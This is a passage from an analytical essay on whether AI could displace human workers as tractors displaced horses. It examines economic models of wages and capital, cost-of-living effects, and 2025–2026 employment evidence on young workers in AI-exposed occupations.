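K_h is the capital that people work with, and K_r is the capital that runs without them. A_h and A_r measure how good the technology is in each use. The exponent a is about 2/3, as before.

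Investors put their money where it earns most, so as long as they use capital in both ways, it has to earn the same return in each. An extra unit of K_r adds A_r to output. An extra unit of K_h adds (1−a) × A_h × (L/K_h)^a. Setting the two equal gives the amount of equipment per worker:

K_h/L = ((1−a) × A_h / A_r)^(1/a)

If machines that run without workers improve, A_r rises and investors move money out of equipment that workers use. If A_r doubles and A_h stays the same, each worker ends up with 65% less equipment.

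Pay is the marginal product of labour, a × A_h × (K_h/L)^(1−a). Putting in the amount of equipment per worker makes pay proportional to

A_h^(1/a) × A_r^(−(1−a)/a)

so pay grows at a rate of

(growth of A_h − (1−a) × growth of A_r) / a

Pay therefore holds steady only if A_h grows at least (1−a) times as fast as A_r, or a third as fast when a is 2/3.

| Growth of A_r per year | Growth of A_h per year | Change in pay per year | Years for pay to fall 90% |
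|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | +3% | never |
| 12% | 4% | 0 | never |
| 12% | 2% | −3% | 77 |
| 30% | 2% | −12% | 19 |

The amount of capital doesn't appear in the model's formula for pay. Once machines that run alone are worth buying, any extra savings go into more of them, and workers get no more equipment than before. So of Tabarrok's two forces, only better technology for people can raise pay in this model, and accumulating more capital can't.

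Horses were in the bottom half of this table. Tabarrok treats a horse's output as constant, which would put A_h growth at about zero while tractors improved. People are better placed because their tools keep improving, and AI is now one of those tools. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* calls the present a "cyborg era", in which people with AI often do better than AI alone. The GitHub developers who published 30% more releases with AI agents gained about as much as they would from seven years of 4% annual growth.

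But such gains have to continue, and A_r may grow much faster than 12% a year. If A_r rose as fast as the price of AI performance has been falling, A_h would have to more than double every year to keep pay steady. That is an extreme case, since A_r covers everything machines make on their own, including houses and meals, and robots have improved much more slowly than software.

The model also leaves out people's preference for services provided by humans, which would keep pay higher for some workers. And it treats everyone's work as the same, so it can't show who would lose most.

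### When average pay rises and some pay collapses

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about total pay, even though he assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power ("compute") and that compute grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Food and energy production are probably bottleneck work, while live performance is probably supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

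After AGI, pay depends on how much compute a person's work saves. If it takes 50 units of compute to do what a worker does in an hour, the worker earns the price of 50 units for that hour. People doing supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the price of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their work. As total compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total pay never falls below its level before AGI.

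Restrepo uses a thought experiment to prove that workers can't earn less with AGI than the value of what they produced before it. In the experiment, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly what they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise the economy's total output. That is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

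For example, suppose total output is the square root of the product of two jobs' outputs. Half of all workers can do only the first job, and the other half can do only the second. Before AI, both groups earn the same wage, set to 1 in the table. AI then becomes able to do both jobs, but one takes more compute than the other.

| Compute for the hard job, relative to the easy one | Pay in the hard job | Pay in the easy job | Average pay |
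|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times as much | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |

Average pay rises with the gap between AI's abilities at the two jobs, which supports Tabarrok's point that uneven abilities help workers on average. But workers whose job is easy for AI lose up to 90% of their pay, and could well fall below subsistence while average pay rises fivefold.

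If AI comes to need a tenth of the compute for both jobs, none of the figures in the table change. Each unit of compute produces ten times as much, so it is worth ten times as much in goods. Davidad's 10 pence an hour is less alarming than it looks for the same reason. If AI alone made everything in the shops, prices would have fallen along with pay, and an hour's pay would buy whatever an hour of AI work could produce.

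This argument works only because the workers in Restrepo's model need nothing but their skill to produce. In the toy model they also need equipment, and anyone who wanted to set up a zone without AGI would have to rent it at the price robot owners were willing to pay. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if land or another resource is scarce. He answers that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. However, workers who own no land would not benefit from higher land rents.

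In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an edited transcript of one of his talks, the economist Anton Korinek says automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold, after which they will suddenly collapse. In a model he built with Donghyun Suh, tasks are complements, so human work stays scarce and well paid as long as enough tasks need people. Past the threshold, human work is no longer scarce, even if machines still can't do everything.

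Restrepo's model can produce a similar drop. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, workers earn a premium while AI can't do their last remaining task, and lose it as soon as AI can. If compute is the limit, the change is gradual, because employers automate a task only when it becomes worth the compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest that both cases could occur at once, with expensive frontier models replacing people gradually and cheap models replacing them suddenly.

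*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) starts from the theory that only human labour creates new value and machines merely pass on the value they already have. It follows almost directly that if AGI replaced nearly all workers and no new fields of work appeared, profits would shrink towards zero along with human labour. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income ends up with the owners of compute. Workers' share would disappear in both models, but only in Restrepo's would anyone else become rich.

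### Would living become cheaper too?

Falling pay is less of a problem if the cost of living falls too. Mokyr and colleagues expect food, clothing and housing to become relatively cheaper, but they think some workers may still need income redistribution to supplement their wages. They also think governments may have to provide food and housing as well as education and health care.

Cheaper feed didn't save most horses, partly because feed was only one of the costs of keeping them. A horse also needed a person to look after it, and that labour became expensive. This is less of a problem for people, because much of what they need from others, such as nursing and childcare, would become cheaper if other people's pay fell, though they would still need land and energy.

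Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on things that machines could make and 40% on the land under its home. If those things become 90% cheaper and land prices don't change, its cost of living falls by 54%. If land prices double, it falls by only 14%, and if they triple, it rises by 26%.

Barnett worries that AI would raise the price of land. Since people could use land for computer hardware and its power supply instead of crops, a large enough population of AIs could make food too expensive for people to buy with their wages. This seems a long way off. At Davidad's figure of a fifth of a square metre each, ten billion AIs would need 2,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Luxembourg. Even if they needed a hundred times as much, they would fill an area about the size of Great Britain, and that land could be desert. Power stations and grids could be scarce for some years, but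 companies can build more of them.

Rich people are more likely to push up land prices soon. They can buy all the machine-made goods they want for very little, which would leave them plenty of money to compete for the best places to live. The number of homes near the centre of a popular city depends much more on land and planning rules than on building costs.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because people also earn income from investments. This is plausible for someone with savings and a paid-off house, who would mostly spend money on goods that machines make cheaply. A tenant with no savings would face the same low wages and would also have to pay rent driven up by richer people bidding for land.

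## What employment figures can and cannot show

Falling pay and disappearing jobs would eventually show up in official statistics, but the history of horses suggests that national totals would be among the last figures to change. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1918, a year after cars reached half of road transport. Narrower figures changed earlier, and each has a rough counterpart for workers.

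| Early sign among horses | When it appeared | Closest figure for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers fell in the most exposed work, off the farm | From about 1910 | Employment in the occupations where AI can do most |
| Breeders registered fewer stallions and raised fewer colts | From about 1915 | Hiring of beginners |
| Grown horses lost more than half their real price | 1915 to 1925 | Pay in exposed occupations, relative to other pay |
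| The average animal grew older | 1923 to 1935 | Average age in exposed occupations |

A sharp fall in employment in one exposed group can be a false alarm. The railway put nearly all the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester out of business, yet English transport later used far more horses. Such a fall could come shortly before a general collapse, or it could mean that a machine has taken over one job and will create others.

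### The national totals in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low. But Rainey reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. The unemployment rate fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, to roughly 170 million. If that million had stayed and found no work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%.

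Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, calls the report "awesomely strong". He thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, leaving employers few people to hire. Slow pay growth is evidence against this. Employers who are short of workers usually have to raise pay, but hourly pay rose more slowly than prices over the year.

For now, AI is also creating jobs. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by heavy investment in AI. Those jobs depend on companies continuing to invest at this pace.

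Output per hour worked outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. If machines had taken over 5% of all working hours that year and output had stayed the same, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5%. AI therefore can't have replaced workers on anything like that scale. If it had taken over half a percent of working hours, the effect would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

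### Why workers' share of income is falling

Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. Estimates that put the labour share nearer 60% also count part of what self-employed people earn.

A simple identity shows how the share can fall while most people keep their jobs:

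labour share = (hourly pay ÷ price of output) ÷ output per hour

With hourly pay up 3.0%, prices up 3.7% and output per hour up 2.1%, the labor share falls by about 2.7% in a year, or about 1.4 percentage points from a level near 50%. The calculation is rough because it uses consumer prices and leaves out benefits. About three quarters of the fall comes from the rise in output per hour, and the rest comes from the fall in real pay.

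AI is only one possible reason why pay fell behind. The American labour share had been falling since the early 2000s, long before companies sold generative AI, and economists have proposed several other causes. Firms moved labour-intensive stages of production abroad, and the work that stayed relies more on equipment. Fewer workers belong to unions, which leaves workers with less power to demand raises when prices jump. Computers and software also need replacing every few years, and that cost counts towards gross income but not pay.

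Workers' share of income has also fallen because customers have moved towards large, very profitable firms. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70% of their income to workers and the most profitable ones pay 40%. If the profitable firms grow from 20% of the economy to 30%, workers' overall share falls from 64% to 61%, although no firm has changed the share it pays.

AI can lower the labour share of income without replacing anyone, because chip makers' profits and the depreciation of data centres both count towards gross domestic income. We would expect the labour share to fall if AI were replacing workers as cars replaced horses, but a fall is weak evidence that this is happening.

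### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of an early sign that AI is replacing workers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who revived the horse comparison with McAfee in 2015, and two Stanford colleagues. They first published the result in August 2025. The updated version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, following the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

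They compared young workers in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the exposed jobs and rose 10% in the rest. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

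An 11% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs barely affects total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard*, this age group made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them had exposed jobs. The fall therefore removes 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11, or less than half a percent, of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. Similarly, the number of off-farm horses nearly halved during the 1910s, but that loss equalled only about 6% of the farm total at its peak.

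The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. The drop in hiring resembles how horse breeders raised fewer colts while the existing animals went on working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found, from records of how people use Claude, that youth employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the AI, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly work alongside it.

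Two papers test the pattern with public data. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that employers file with the government. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses those records and a monthly household survey.

| Source of the data | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, exposed against less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | −19% |
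| Employer records, Tucker | Ages 22–24, most exposed fifth of industries, where employment in less exposed ones was stable | 10 quarters after ChatGPT | −12% |
| Employer records, Meng and Chen | Ages 22–24 against 35–44, exposed against other industries | 2021–22 to end of 2025 | −16% |
| Household survey, Meng and Chen | Ages 22–25 against 30–49, exposed against other occupations | To September 2026 | −12%, or −2% by another method |

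The household survey is the weakest support. Its estimate nearly vanishes when Meng and Chen give each occupation in each state equal weight.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap between the most and least exposed fifths. The gap halves, from 18 percentage points to 9, when they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

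The timing also complicates the case for AI as the cause. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have lost about 30 since mid-2020, so about 17 points of the loss remain to be explained after the earlier gain is subtracted. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier ones. A later start coincides less closely with ChatGPT's release, but it is more plausible, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around AI within months.

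ADP's clients may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

The most serious challenge comes from earlier recessions. Meng and Chen repeated their calculation for the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and found gaps of about 15% and 18%, close to the recent 16%. Young office workers apparently fall behind whenever firms cut hiring, with or without AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those earlier periods, whereas this time they didn't, and the gap opened without a recession.

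Interest rates seem to explain less. Tucker estimates that they account for at most a quarter of the relative fall in youth employment up to mid-2025.

A shortage of AI-exposed jobs also hasn't produced a wave of jobless graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when they enter the job market, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even after counting graduates who wanted work but weren't searching. *Class of 2026*, from the Washington think tank EPI, reports that unemployment had risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, which also suggests a general cause. Both findings fit the payroll data if some graduates are taking less exposed jobs, where youth employment has grown. That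 would still be a loss for people who trained for more exposed jobs.

European data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, although firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) finds fewer people starting their careers in exposed occupations, but stable employment overall.

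Young people have very probably found it harder to enter jobs exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, because their employment has fallen most where people use it to automate work. The size of AI's effect is uncertain, and the payroll gap, the highest figure in the table, probably overstates it.

Pay might fall before employment, as horse prices fell before horse numbers, but the evidence conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It finds that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

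The effect in their data is strongest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest. Low-paid workers got unusually fast raises just after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have little to do with AI. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which firms can cut more easily. Neither study rules out a fall in relative pay, but there is no sign yet of a drop like the halving of horse prices.

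### McCrory and Amodei

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of economics have drawn different conclusions from this record (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called it a "general labor substitute for humans". He sounded more hopeful in May, when he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill people's time. In June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

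The economist Peter McCrory wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Unemployment among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates had not worsened relative to other workers. He noted that no occupation on the government's list has all its tasks done by Claude, and that people still have to direct the system and catch its errors. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

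McCrory is right about the record so far. For Amodei's lower figure of 10% to come true by May 2030, when his five years end, about 10 million more Americans would have to be unemployed. Starting from November 2026, that is roughly 240,000 a month for three and a half years. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 136,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI over three years, or about 3,800 a month. That count leaves out people whom firms never hired, but Amodei's forecast would still require unemployment from AI to rise much faster.

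McCrory's evidence is less useful for judging whether such a change is coming. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. This is a serious gap because the clearest effect so far is on the hiring of beginners, which McCrory acknowledges has softened in exposed jobs.

Claude can't do all of any job, but the Fordson tractor couldn't do all the work on a corn farm either, and farmers kept their horses for the rest. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measures exposure by combining what language models could do with how people actually use them. That suits a study of present effects, but it can't show which tasks AI will take over next.

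The two men therefore disagree mainly about future AI systems. McCrory accepts that if AI begins to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for an outcome like the one Amodei fears, though he doesn't expect it soon.

### The investors' argument

David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in May 2026 that fears of mass job loss are a "complete fantasy" based on the lump-of-labour fallacy. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his case. George says that farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. He also says that spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by 1.5 million. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper, based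 on four surveys, in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected employment over three years.

His firm has invested billions in AI companies and would benefit if the public worried less, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It is an argument against the idea that the amount of work is fixed, which the horse analogy doesn't assume. American farmers used nearly four times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1920, but tractors supplied all of the increase.

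In each of George's examples, people got the new work because the machine couldn't do it. A tractor can't staff a hospital, and a spreadsheet can't advise a client. The precedent doesn't apply if AI can do both the bookkeeper's job and the analyst's. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* uses the horse story as reassurance because the car created work for mechanics and road builders, but those jobs went to people, not horses.

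The surveys are good evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far, but they can't show whether it will replace workers later. A survey of American farmers in 1910, when they had only about 1,000 tractors, would have found no effect on the horses that tractors later replaced.

### What would tell the positions apart

Steady employment over the next few years would fit all three positions: that AI will replace workers as cars replaced horses, that people will still have work, and that replacement will take decades. Other observations would favour one position over the others.

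| What to watch | Workers go the way of horses | People keep a place | Replacement takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | Their numbers start to fall, through less hiring and then layoffs | Their numbers keep growing, and hiring of beginners recovers | The gap stays mostly among the young and widens slowly |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Starting pay falls behind other jobs, then everyone's does | Pay rises for the tasks AI can't do | Pay moves with other jobs |
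| Work that AI does without a person checking it | It spreads quickly, and displaced workers find only worse-paid jobs | It spreads, but displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay | It stays rare even where AI is capable |
| New kinds of work | AI does most of them from the start | Firms hire people for them | They appear slowly, as firms reorganise |
| Output per hour | Growth rises far above 2% while total hours fall | Growth rises and total hours hold up | Growth stays near 2% |

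The first row may give the earliest answer. The Stanford dashboard already shows muted signs of the same divergence among workers up to age 34. If the divergence reached people in their forties without a recession, the explanations based on remote work and pandemic schooling would look much weaker.

The evidence in the third row would be the most decisive because only it would show what happens once a machine can work without a person. Few occupations have reached that point, but driving may soon. If Waymo's cars keep spreading, researchers can compare drivers' pay and next jobs in cities with and without the cars.

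Some forecasts are easy to check because they have end dates. McCrory's runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030. RethinkX expects robots mainly to fill vacancies for about a decade before unemployment becomes serious, so steady employment until the mid-2030s would be consistent with its forecast. Its prediction that robot work will cost under $1 an hour before 2035 is easier to test, because prices should already be falling steeply by 2030.
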